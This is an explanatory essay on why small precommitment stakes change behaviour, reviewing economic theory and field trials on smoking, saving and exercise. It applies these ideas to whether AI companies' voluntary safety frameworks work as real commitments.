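# Why small precommitment stakes change behavior, and what this means for voluntary AI safety pledges

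## What is a commitment device, and in what sense is a safety pledge one?

A commitment device is an arrangement that someone makes in advance to make it easier to follow through on their own plan later. A smoker sets one up when she gives a friend $100 to keep if she smokes before the end of the month, and a student does so when he leaves his phone at home before going to the library. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1950s, mostly among people trying to save, exercise, lose weight or give something up. Since 2023, several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made similar pledges. They said early on, when the promise required little of them, what they would do if their models became dangerous. The similarity is easy to overstate, in part because people use the word "commitment" for several different acts.

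### A definition with two conditions

Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, reviewed the research and found no one-line definition of a commitment device. They describe it as an arrangement that restricts a person's future choices by making some of them less attractive or ruling them out. Its main aim must be to help the person follow their own plan, and the threat to that plan must come from the person, not from changing prices or other people. The arrangement must also have no strategic purpose toward anyone else. A season ticket to the opera may be a commitment device if the buyer wants to make herself become more cultured, but not if she buys it to stop her husband from going to a football game.

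The ticket is the same in both cases. Bryan and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that nobody can identify a commitment device from its terms alone, without knowing why the person signed. That reason is hard to determine for individuals and harder for companies, which seldom do anything for a single reason.

The stake is what the person loses by breaking the commitment. It can be money, reputation or self-respect, and the kind of stake separates hard commitments from soft ones. A hard commitment carries a material penalty or restriction. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a savings account on which the saver forfeits the interest after missing a monthly instalment. A soft commitment carries only psychological or social costs. Their example is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". The owner can still spend that money on a new sofa, and the only deterrent is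 that she would notice herself doing it.

There is no sharp line between hard and soft commitments, and soft ones are less well understood. Bryan and colleagues thought soft commitments were more common but found very little satisfactory theory to explain them. Under standard models, it is unclear why a label on an account should be more than cheap talk, the economists' term for words that carry no penalty and so should not affect behavior. The published version of the review, *Commitment Devices* (2010), still put the distinction between hard and soft commitments first among its findings.

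### The person who plans and the person who acts

Someone who reliably did what they had planned would have no use for a commitment device. The usual explanation for why people abandon their plans is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. The economist Richard Thaler illustrates this with a choice between apples. Someone may prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but almost nobody prefers one apple in a year to two apples in a year and a day. The extra wait is one day in both cases, but only the first case offers an apple immediately.

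In a survey reported by Bryan and colleagues, microfinance clients in the Philippines said whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 250 in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 in six months or 250 in seven. Over a range of sums, 28 percent were more patient about the distant pair than about the near one. In a study in India that used real money, the figure was 20 percent. These are sizeable minorities, but the answers have other possible explanations. For instance, people may treat "a year" and "a year and a day" as roughly the same date and take the larger sum.

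A person with present bias learns nothing new between planning and acting. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gave the example of two hotel guests. A traveller who expects to want the late movie will ordinarily make sure the room has a television. Another traveller, who correctly predicts that he will want to watch the movie, asks for a room without a television so that he can't.

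A person has reason to want a commitment device only if he expects to have trouble keeping to his plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) distinguished "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own lapses, from "naive" people, who do not. A naive person who plans to start a diet on Monday sees no need for a commitment device because he expects to follow through.

### Where the idea came from

The word "precommit" entered economics with Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up and ignore his pleas for release. Strotz showed that a person who does not discount the future at a constant rate will generally disobey his own best plan, even if everything turns out as he expected. Someone who notices this can settle for plans he will follow, or he can precommit, either irrevocably or "by contriving a penalty for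 his future self". Strotz himself, for example, chose to take his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

Strotz also tried to explain why people do not precommit more often. He argued that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will turn up, so they also make sacrifices to keep their options open. Almost sixty years later, Laibson (2015) still called commitment "a problematic prediction, since we see so little of it in the economy". A company that leaves itself room to revise a pledge may be making an excuse, but it may also be responding sensibly to the uncertainty Strotz described.

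Thomas Schelling started instead with bargaining between governments, where a negotiator gains by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces how Schelling moved from this work in the 1950s to applying the same tactics to self-control in smokers and dieters in the 1970s. His *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) describes people as if each were two rivals, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. The one who adores tobacco needs only occasional control to spoil the other's plan.

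In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler (1977) treated a person as an organisation. The version published in 1981 describes a farsighted planner who must manage a myopic doer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted this planner-doer model among Thaler's main contributions. The model bears on AI companies because Shefrin and Thaler likened the conflict inside a person to the one between a firm's owners and managers, and held that people and firms use the same techniques to contain it. Strotz, too, had written that his decision-maker "may be a firm or an individual". So the theory has long allowed for the idea that a company might need protection from its own later decisions, but none of these papers tested whether companies do need it.

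### What counts as a small stake

Bryan and colleagues work through the case of a runner, Rachel, who is about to set out on ten miles and suspects that she will slow to a walk. She signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she does. Let *B* be the benefit of running as it seems to her out on the road, and *C* the cost as it seems to her then. Without a contract she walks whenever *C* is greater than *B*. With a stake *S* she keeps running if

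*B* + *S* > *C*, or in other words if *S* > *C* − *B*.

The stake therefore only has to cover the gap between the cost of keeping the commitment and the benefits she already feels. Suppose that at mile six the rest of the run seems worth $40 to her and the discomfort seems like $45. A $6 stake will keep her going, though it is a small fraction of the cost. Now suppose she has a bad knee and the discomfort seems like $1,500. Then she will walk even with a $1,000 stake, and lose the money.

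A stake is small if it is worth little compared with what someone gives up by keeping the commitment, whatever the dollar amount. Six dollars can be enough for Rachel, while a fine of several million would be trifling to a company if keeping its commitment meant holding back a product worth billions. People also misjudge how large a stake they need. In *When Commitment Fails*, John studied clients who chose their own penalties and then defaulted, and suggests that many had chosen penalties too weak for their self-control problems.

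### Binding oneself, promising, announcing

In everyday speech, "commitment" can mean several things. A dieter who empties the cupboard of biscuits is binding her later self. A builder who agrees to finish by June or refund the deposit is making a promise to someone else and giving that person a reason to believe it. A man who says at a party that he is going to learn Italian is announcing an intention.

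Self-binding needs no audience, but it needs something that the later self cannot easily undo. A legal contract won't serve, as Schelling noted. A promise "requires an addressee", he wrote, and the person who receives a promise can always release the person who gave it, so nobody can make a legally binding contract with himself. He called a promise to oneself a "vow" and observed that it has no standing at law, although a religious or fraternal order may give it moral or even coercive support.

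A promise to someone else works through that person's expectations, so it has force only if they believe the promiser must keep it or make amends. Schelling's early example, which Fontaine retells, is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to accept $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves nothing, since any buyer would say so. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, the seller has to believe him. Bryan and colleagues would not count this bet as a commitment device in their sense, because the buyer has no trouble with self-control and is trying to change what the seller does.

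Scholars of international relations call this tying hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes it as a signal that harms the sender only if the sender later reneges. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and listed public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example. That classification assumes that somebody will penalize the company for breaking its word, because otherwise the commitment doesn't tie its hands.

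An announcement carries no such penalty. It may sincerely describe current plans, but sincerity is a poor guide to whether people carry them out. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions for 2007, in which 52 percent were confident of success and 12 percent succeeded. The line between an announcement and a soft commitment is blurred. Savani, in *The Effectiveness of Commitment Devices*, counts a New Year's resolution as a simple commitment device. That classification fits if the person would feel real shame at dropping the resolution, but less well if they would forget it within weeks.

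### The pledges of AI developers

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the history. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve documents, and conditions for halting development in eight.

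Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. As METR quotes it, one of OpenAI's "High" thresholds is reached when a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Such a model must have suitable security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. According to Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can agree to the same commitment, because it requires little until the capability appears. Karnofsky writes as an advocate who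 helped develop the idea and was urging companies to adopt it, though he also describes how hard it is to test whether a model is near a threshold. He intended if-then commitments to be used in regulation as well as in voluntary pledges.

These pledges resemble Rachel's contract because of their if-then form. The company makes its plan when it has little to lose by waiting, and the test comes later, when it has a finished model that it would like to sell. But a safety pledge fits Bryan and colleagues' strict definition badly. The threat to the plan comes partly from rivals, not only from the company's own weakness of will, and the company would also like the pledge to reassure governments, customers and employees. The pledge can qualify as a commitment device only in the looser sense, in which an arrangement may both help a company keep to its plan and impress outsiders.

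A safety pledge is also weak as a promise because the developer may be able to release itself from it. All twelve frameworks contain provisions for updating them, and to the extent that the developer alone decides on the update, it is in the same position as Schelling's man who promises himself not to smoke. It is also often hard to tell whether a developer has broken its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* assessed twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cautiously describes the frameworks' contents as measures that developers "intend to implement", wording that fits an announced plan better than a promise.

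The stake is also hard to pin down, because a company normally puts up no deposit under a voluntary framework. It mostly risks its reputation, since others may trust it less, buy less from it, or decline to work for it or invest in it. Losing face is a soft penalty for an individual, but it can reduce a company's revenue and so be as material as a fine, provided that customers and investors actually react. Law may also raise the stake, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the companies, found their frameworks fuller than before but with "weak teeth". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the same index that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

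Any safety pledge raises two questions. The first is whether the company has bound its own later decisions, made outsiders a promise they can hold it to, or only announced its current intentions. The second is what the company would lose by breaking the pledge, and whether that loss would outweigh the gain from releasing a model that the pledge requires it to hold back.

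## How much do small financial stakes change behavior?

Economists have tested commitment devices on smokers, savers, gym members and office workers. They usually offer a contract to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who received no offer. On average the contracts help, but only modestly, because most people turn down a contract that puts their own money at risk, and many of those who sign lose it.

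Take-up is the share of people offered a commitment who accept it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of the offer on everyone who received it, including those who refused. Economists rely on this average because people who accept differ from those who refuse. In the smoking trial described below, 74 percent of those who accepted had already said they would quit within six months, against 48 percent of those who refused. A comparison of these two groups would partly reflect how keen they already were to quit. Comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't avoids this bias.

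### Smokers who bet on themselves

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports the best-known trial of a deposit contract, in which people put up their own money and lose it if they miss their goal. Staff from a local bank approached smokers in the street on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. Of the 2,000 smokers who took part, the bank offered 781 a savings account that they could open with at least 50 pesos, about $1. Bank staff encouraged account holders to add the money they would normally spend on cigarettes, and a collector visited most of them every week. After six months, account holders took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and the bank gave everyone else's money to charity.

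Eighty-three people, or 11 percent, signed. Their balances grew to an average of about 550 pesos. That is only $11, but the researchers roughly estimated that it was a fifth of a participant's monthly income.

The more telling test was a surprise one at twelve months, half a year after anyone last had money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The range depends on what one assumes about the people the testers could not find, who made up 36 percent of the trial's largest wave. If everyone without a test result was still smoking, the control group's pass rate was about 9 percent, and the offer raised it by more than a third. The contract had a weaker effect on those who signed it than this suggests, since 15 of the 29 signers who passed at six months failed at twelve.

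These figures also show how a large effect on a few people becomes a small effect on everyone. If a contract changes the behavior only of those who sign it, then

effect on everyone offered = take-up × effect on those who sign.

Giné and colleagues' lowest estimate is that the contract raised the quit rate among signers by 31 percentage points. If the bank offers the contract to 1,000 smokers, about 106 sign, and 31 percent of them, or 33 people, quit because of it. The other 894 behave as they would have without the offer, so the quit rate among all 1,000 rises by 3.3 percentage points.

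However, the contract can't have raised the signers' pass rate by 31 points, because only 21 of the 83 signers, or 25 percent, passed the test at twelve months. Even if all 21 would otherwise have gone on smoking, they would account for a gain of only 2.7 points across the 781 people who received the offer. If 9 percent of the signers would have quit anyway, as in the control group, the gain falls to 1.7 points. The rest of the measured 3.4-point effect may be chance, since the margin of error runs from about zero to 7 points. The offer may also have helped some of the people who refused it. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about such a contract could make quitting seem more feasible.

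There are other reasons for caution. The researchers could not separate the effect of the money from that of the weekly visits. When the bank offered the account without a collector, only 4 percent signed. Karlan and Zinman also disclosed ties to stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online. Karlan was its president, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

### Deposits compared with rewards

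*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared rewards with deposits as ways to help people quit smoking. The trial randomly assigned more than 2,500 employees of the American company CVS Caremark, and their relatives and friends, to usual care or one of four programs. Two programs paid about $800 to people who stayed off cigarettes for six months. The other two asked for a $150 deposit, which, according to NEJM Journal Watch, successful participants got back as part of a total payment of $800. The other $650 was not their own money.

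Ninety percent of smokers offered a reward program accepted it, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered a deposit program. Among everyone offered a reward program, 15.7 percent stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 10.2 percent for the deposit programs and 6 percent for usual care. The reward programs were still ahead at twelve months. But Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among the minority who would have accepted either kind of program, the quit rate was about 13 percentage points higher when $150 of their own money was at risk than when that $150 was added to the reward.

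So deposits seem to work better than rewards for the people who accept them, but offering deposits seems to get fewer people to quit smoking overall. An employer who wants as many people as possible to quit should offer rewards, at least if it can afford them.

In *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021) tried to get around the low take-up by asking people to stake money they did not have yet. Their 311 participants were Connecticut smokers on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Those in the incentive groups could earn up to $300 over two months, mostly by quitting. The researchers asked one group at the outset whether they wanted to put future earnings into a deposit contract for the following four months, and 26 of 59 (44 percent) agreed. They asked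 another group only after the two months, when the money was already theirs. Six people in that group had quit and so had something to stake, and none of them agreed.

Six people are too few to prove much, but the contrast is consistent with people finding it easier to risk money before they have it. The trial barely tested the contracts themselves, because few participants quit in the first two months and most of the contracts signed in advance therefore never held any money. Staff shortages had also left the trial with about a fifth of the 1,500 participants it needed, and Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether any version of the program had worked.

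Reviews that combine many trials give firmer evidence, but about financial incentives in general rather than deposits alone. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 studies of incentives for quitting smoking, deposits included, which found an odds ratio of 1.49 at the longest follow-up. If 10 percent of smokers would have quit without an incentive, that means about 14 percent quit with one. A later Cochrane review, which *Vaping cessation interventions* summarizes, covered 33 studies with 21,600 participants and reported high-certainty evidence of a long-term benefit. However, a 2024 trial by Kendzor and colleagues gave 320 smokers of low socioeconomic status counselling and medication, with or without payments for staying off cigarettes, and found no significant difference after 26 weeks. Together, these results strengthen the case that money tied to quitting helps on average, although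 perhaps less among poorer smokers. They don't show how much a deposit adds, because the Kendzor trial paid rewards and the 30-study analysis combined rewards with deposits.

### Locking money away

In a savings trial, the stake can be access to one's own money. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with the same Philippine bank to offer an account that locked a client's savings until she reached a date or an amount she had chosen. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account and differed only in this restriction. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them. Of those, 202 (28 percent) accepted, more than twice the share who signed up to risk their money on quitting smoking.

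After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people who received the offer than in the control group, a gain equal to 82 percent of their starting savings. The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the starting balances were small. The estimate was also imprecise, and the gain was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The gain was unevenly spread, and half of the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. According to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs such trials, the account seems to have helped about 10 percent of the treatment group save more.

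A third group of clients received a visit from a bank marketer and the same encouragement to set savings goals, but no offer of the locked account. Savings grew by an average of 288 pesos more among clients offered the account than in this marketing group, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of clients whose savings grew at all is a cruder measure, but less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was about 6 percentage points higher among clients offered the account than in the marketing group, and 10 points higher than in the control group. Some of the benefit may have come from the visit, but probably not all of it.

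Ashraf, Karlan and Yin followed up with the same clients in *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006). The extra savings had not come out of savings held elsewhere. But after two and a half years, the gain had shrunk from 81 percent to 33 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Even the heavy users had stopped using the account after the first year. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the bank might have needed to keep helping clients set new goals, which would probably have cost more than it could earn on such small deposits.

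Weaker restrictions have sometimes lasted longer. In *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013), Dupas and Robinson gave members of savings clubs simple devices for putting aside money for health costs. According to a table by the Center for Global Development, take-up was 65 to 93 percent, and 39 percent of respondents still used their device three years later. Two of the devices increased health spending by at least two-thirds. Under an American plan called Save More Tomorrow, designed by Thaler and Benartzi, employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. They can cancel by filling in a form, so they have no money at stake. Ashraf and colleagues recount that participants' savings rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of income in 40 months. That comparison did not come from a randomized trial, and people who join such a plan may already want to save more. Still, most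 participants stayed in the plan, so a penalty cannot be the only thing that makes a commitment last.

### Gym visits and a day's pay

Paying people to exercise usually works for as long as the payments last. In *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) tested whether a deposit contract could make the effect last longer. They paid employees of a large American company to use its gym for four weeks, then offered some of them a chance to stake money on continuing. The payments alone left only a small lasting change. Among employees who were also offered the contract, the researchers could still detect a difference several years later.

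This is the longest-lasting result of any trial discussed here, which is somewhat surprising because only 12 percent of people took the contract. Either the contract had a very large effect on a few employees, or the offer also influenced some who turned it down, as with the Philippine smokers.

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, studied data-entry workers in India who could stake part of their wages on meeting a daily target. The workers normally earned a fixed rate for each unit of output. Under the optional contract, they set their own target and received only half the rate if they missed it. The contract paid nothing extra for hitting the target, so it could only lower their pay. Workers still chose it 36 percent of the time, and having the option raised average output by about 2 percent.

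The workers made this choice repeatedly, whereas participants in most trials make it only once. Their early choices seem to have been partly guesswork. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports that workers who showed signs of poor self-control were more likely to choose the contract, but only after they had some experience with it.

Take-up also depends on whose money people stand to lose. Carrera and colleagues collected 33 studies of commitment contracts. Among contracts with penalties, average take-up was 22 percent when people risked their own money and 47 percent when they risked money the researchers had provided. People can be even more willing to risk something other than money. In a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), 37 of 51 MBA students chose binding deadlines for their assignments, with lower grades as the penalty for lateness. The deadlines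 improved their work, though the students did not always choose the best ones.

### People who sign and then fail

A trial can produce a good average result even when most of the people who sign up lose money. Two-thirds of the smokers who opened an account in the Philippines failed the test at six months. John's study of defaulting savers, mentioned in the previous section, found a similar pattern with a different savings product, also in the Philippines. Bank clients saving for a large expense, such as school fees, chose an amount, a date, a weekly deposit and a penalty. If they fell more than two deposits behind, the bank closed the account, took the penalty and returned the rest.

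About 27 percent of the people offered this account opened one, and on average those offered it saved much more than those who were not. Yet 55 percent of the people who opened an account defaulted, typically losing one to two days' wages, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* Clients' financial literacy and attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict who would default, so a bank could not have used them to identify and warn the people most likely to lose money.

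John also reviewed how often people had kept their commitments in earlier studies and found that failure rates above half were common. But people who fail are not necessarily harmed. Giné and colleagues point out that the smokers who failed lost an average of 277 pesos, about $5.50, while those who passed had put an average of 1,080 pesos at risk. Several said they had cut down on cigarettes without stopping. A smoker who loses $5.50 in a serious attempt to quit may not regret it. This reasoning applies less well to John's savers, because the account was supposed to leave them with more money and many of them had to pay a fine.

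Higher penalties might help clients who need only slightly more pressure to keep saving, but they would take more money from those who default because they fall ill or lose a job. Better information might help people judge what they can manage, although Innovations for Poverty Action concedes that financial education has a poor record of changing behavior.

### People who sign by mistake

The usual reading of these trials is that anyone who accepts a contract with no financial upside must know that they have a self-control problem. Carrera and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind the earlier gym trial, tested this on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked each person to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Forty-nine percent chose the second option, although it had no financial upside.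 The share was 64 percent when the target was 8 visits and 32 percent when it was 16.

The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to people who went to the gym *fewer* times than the target. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted it. Nearly half of the people who had chosen a contract to exercise more also chose one to exercise less at the same threshold, though it makes no sense to want both.

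Some of these people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have liked saying yes to an offer. When few people really want the contract, such errors raise take-up, because more people accept by mistake than decline by mistake. Suppose that 5 people in 100 want it, and that everyone makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time. On average, 4.5 of the 5 accept, along with 9.5 of the other 95. Take-up is then 14 percent, and about two-thirds of the people who accept don't want the contract.

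The participants were attentive and competent with numbers. About 95 percent answered two arithmetic questions correctly, and fewer than 4 percent failed an attention check. They also distinguished between the contracts. Those who expected to visit often thought they would do well under the contract for more visits and badly under the one for fewer. In two of the study's three waves, some participants first saw a record of their past visits and learned that members tended to overestimate how often they would come. This made their expectations more realistic, and fewer of them wanted the contract to exercise more. If people signed because they understood their own weakness, understanding it better should have made them more eager to sign.

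The researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random to some participants, whether or not they had said they wanted it. It increased visits over the four weeks by 3.5 among those who had wanted it and by 4 among those who had not. A financial stake seems to work about as well on people who would not have volunteered for one. But 35 percent of those who had wanted the contract missed the target and lost the $80. Using a model of how much participants valued exercise in the long run, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose a contract ended up $8 to $19 worse off on average. Bai, Handel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about commitment contracts for patients with high blood pressure in India.

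It is unclear how far this result extends to other trials. The $80 came from the researchers, and people may think harder when they are risking their own money. Carrera and colleagues accept that people might make fewer mistakes when the stakes are larger. Confusion is also a less likely explanation for the smokers in the Philippines, because 80 percent of those who signed went on to make further deposits. But the gym study does undermine the assumption that high take-up shows real demand. Only about half of the 33 studies that Carrera and colleagues collected mention that something else might explain why people accepted.

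### Does the size of the stake matter?

Most of these trials compared people who received an offer with people who did not. They can therefore show that a stake of a certain size had an effect, but not whether a smaller one would have worked as well or a larger one better. Researchers would have to randomly vary the size of the stake, while keeping everything else the same, to find out.

In the smoking trial, the people who passed had deposited almost four times as much as those who failed. The larger deposits may not have caused the difference, because the smokers chose their own deposits and someone who is confident of quitting will put in more. Giné and colleagues say they cannot infer cause and effect from the pattern. Halpern and colleagues used a single deposit of $150. Kathryn Saulsgiver, a researcher on that trial, told Psychiatric News (2015) that more work was needed to find the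 "sweet spots" at which a deposit attracts enough people and still changes their behavior.

The evidence on the size of rewards is better. In the gym study, Carrera and colleagues randomly assigned participants different payments per visit. Participants went 7.2 times in four weeks without payment and 13.3 times at $7 a visit. The researchers estimate from a model that paying everyone $1.90 a visit would have raised average attendance by 1.2 visits, as much as offering everyone the $80 contract for 12 visits. So a small payment can have a measurable effect if everyone receives it. Size may matter more for whether the effect lasts. Giné and colleagues contrast two American trials by Volpp and colleagues. Modest bonuses got smokers to quit only for a short time in one trial, while bonuses of $250 and $400 produced lasting results in the other. But the trials involved different people in different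 settings, so the size of the bonus may not explain the difference.

Beshears and colleagues (2020) varied the penalty itself in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* They gave people money to divide between accounts. Carrera and colleagues report that participants put 39 to 46 percent of it into an account that charged a penalty for early withdrawal, and 56 percent into one that prohibited early withdrawal. Stricter terms therefore do not necessarily discourage people from committing. But the study measured how much people chose to commit, not the smallest penalty that would have kept them from spending the money.

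In the 2021 revision of their paper, Carrera and colleagues still listed the effect of varying the stakes within one group of people as a question for future research. Until someone answers it, the trials support only the narrower claim that stakes of modest dollar value change what some people do.

The difficulty of the goal may matter as much as the size of the penalty. John's savers stood to lose one or two days' wages, and more than half of them defaulted. The data-entry workers in India stood to lose half a day's pay, and they met their targets 97 percent of the time. Innovations for Poverty Action attributes the difference to the groups' goals. The savers had committed to saving more than they were used to, while the workers seem to have set targets near their usual minimum, mainly to stop themselves from going home early.

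## Why would a small stake be enough?

Rachel, the runner, needed a stake only large enough to cover the gap between the discomfort of running and the benefits she already felt. Her example doesn't explain why someone who wants to run would face such a gap. Economists usually attribute it to present bias, but present bias can't explain all the trial results, and it gives no reason for anyone to keep a promise with no money at stake.

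### The arithmetic of present bias

Suppose an act has a cost *c* when someone does it and a benefit *b* later. A present-biased person multiplies everything in the future by a factor β (beta), which is below 1. A week beforehand, β reduces the cost and the benefit equally, so the person plans to act if *b* ≥ *c*. On the day, β reduces only the benefit, so the person acts only if β*b* ≥ *c*.

Bryan and colleagues trace this version of the model to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). Because β applies equally to all future dates, it makes no difference to a choice between two of them. Take the question that researchers put to microfinance clients in the Philippines, and let β be 0.7. An offer of 250 pesos in a month feels like 175, so the client takes 200 pesos now. But 200 pesos in six months feels like 140 and 250 pesos in seven months feels like 175, so here the same client is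 willing to wait. (The full model also reduces value steadily with each further month of delay, which matters little over short periods.)

Now suppose the person will later lose a stake *s* if they don't act. They go ahead if

β(*b* + *s*) ≥ *c*, or in other words if *s* ≥ *c*/β − *b*.

Let *c* be 10, *b* be 12 and β be 0.7. The planner wants to go ahead because *b* exceeds *c* by 2. On the day, though, the benefit feels like only 8.4, so the person backs out. A stake of about 2.3, less than a quarter of *c*, is enough to change that.

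If the cost rises to 16 and everything else stays the same, the necessary stake rises to about 10.9, nearly five times as much. Present bias accounts for about 6.9 of that, and the other 4 is how much the act's cost now exceeds its value, even to the planner. So a small stake can correct a self-control problem, but not a real conflict of interest. Someone who signs a contract expecting a cost of 10 may find that it is 16 when the time comes to act. The same may happen to a company whose rivals have pulled ahead since it made a pledge.

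Even when the planner wants the act, a small stake is not always enough. If β were 0.4, the original act would need a stake of 13, which is more than the cost of the act itself. So when someone breaks a commitment despite a sizeable penalty, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the person had very little self-control or had discovered that the plan was bad. Economists who use the model usually treat the planner's preferences as the right ones, but Bryan and colleagues point out that this is an assumption and is difficult to test. Rachel may understand how much running hurts better at mile six than she did at home, because people forget pain.

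### Misjudging one's own weakness

Between O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated and naive people are those who know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. Suppose a woman's β is 0.7 and she believes it is 0.8. She calculates that a stake of 0.5 will keep her to her plan, and signs up for a stake of 1 to be safe. On the day, she needs a stake of 2.3 to follow through, so she fails and loses her money. If she had believed she had no present bias, she would have seen no reason to sign and would have lost nothing. People who underestimate their present bias can therefore lose more money than people who are unaware of it. This fits John's savers, who chose their own penalties and mostly defaulted.

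In Eliaz and Spiegler's (2006) model, by contrast, a person knows that she might give in, though she may underestimate the probability. Bryan and colleagues find it harder to call her decision to sign a mistake, because she knew she might lose. This difference affects how one judges the smokers who forfeited their deposits. If they were sure they would quit, the bank's chosen charity profited from an illusion. If they thought they had one chance in three of quitting, they may have made a reasonable bet.

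### Losses that weigh more than gains

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one would enjoy gaining it. If the person in the example minds losses twice as much as equal gains, a stake of about 1.1 will be as effective as 2.3 would be without loss aversion. Loss aversion, unlike present bias alone, is also a reason to expect deposits to work better than rewards of the same size.

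The smoking trial by Halpern and colleagues comes close to testing whether people respond only to the difference between the payoffs for success and failure. In both kinds of program, participants who quit ended up $800 better off than those who did not. With a reward, they gained $800 if they quit and nothing if they didn't, while with a deposit they gained $650 or lost $150. If only the difference mattered, both programs would have worked equally well, but deposits worked better among people who would have accepted either.

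Loss aversion is a natural explanation, but participants who handed over $150 were declaring that they meant to quit, and the declaration itself may have had an effect. The researchers also had to infer the result for a minority of participants whom they could not directly identify.

If people do dislike losses this much, the risk of losing a deposit would motivate those who sign up, but it would also discourage people from signing up. That may be why so few smokers accepted a deposit program.

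### Keeping count

A contract gives a person a target and a date for checking whether they met it. Someone who vaguely intends to spend less may never notice that they failed. If contracts work by drawing attention to the target, keeping a record should change behavior even when the person has nothing to lose.

There is some evidence that a small stake can be enough. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, cite research by Soman (2001), which found that people who had paid by cheque, and so had written down the amount, remembered their recent spending much better than people who had paid by credit card. Writing down the amount also made people less inclined to buy more, as did seeing the money leave their account at once. George Ainslie, on whose work Bénabou and Tirole build, reports that patients who record their impulsive acts commit fewer of them. In a survey by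 Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy (2003), 37 percent of respondents set a detailed budget, and 45 percent of those said their spending would rise a great deal without it. This is only their own opinion, but nothing except the budget was holding their spending down.

Attention could explain part of the trials' results, since bank staff visited many of the Philippine smokers and savers. It could also explain why adding commitments does not always help. In Savani's two field experiments with people trying to lose weight, commitment devices improved health behaviors but had mixed effects on weight, and she warns of "commitment overload". If people responded only to penalties, a second penalty should do no harm, but it might well distract someone who can keep track of only a few things at a time.

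None of these studies varied how clearly a goal separated success from failure. The argument for a clear line comes mostly from theory, particularly Bénabou and Tirole's account of what people learn from their own lapses.

### Lapses as precedents

Bénabou and Tirole assume that people do not know how strong their own will is and cannot reliably remember how strong a past temptation felt. People can remember what they did, so they judge themselves by that. A dieter who eats the dessert may conclude that she can't diet, and stop trying. Her confidence in her own willpower is at stake, and her fear of losing it gives her a reason to refuse the dessert. Economists call this self-signalling, because she chooses partly for what she will learn about herself from the choice.

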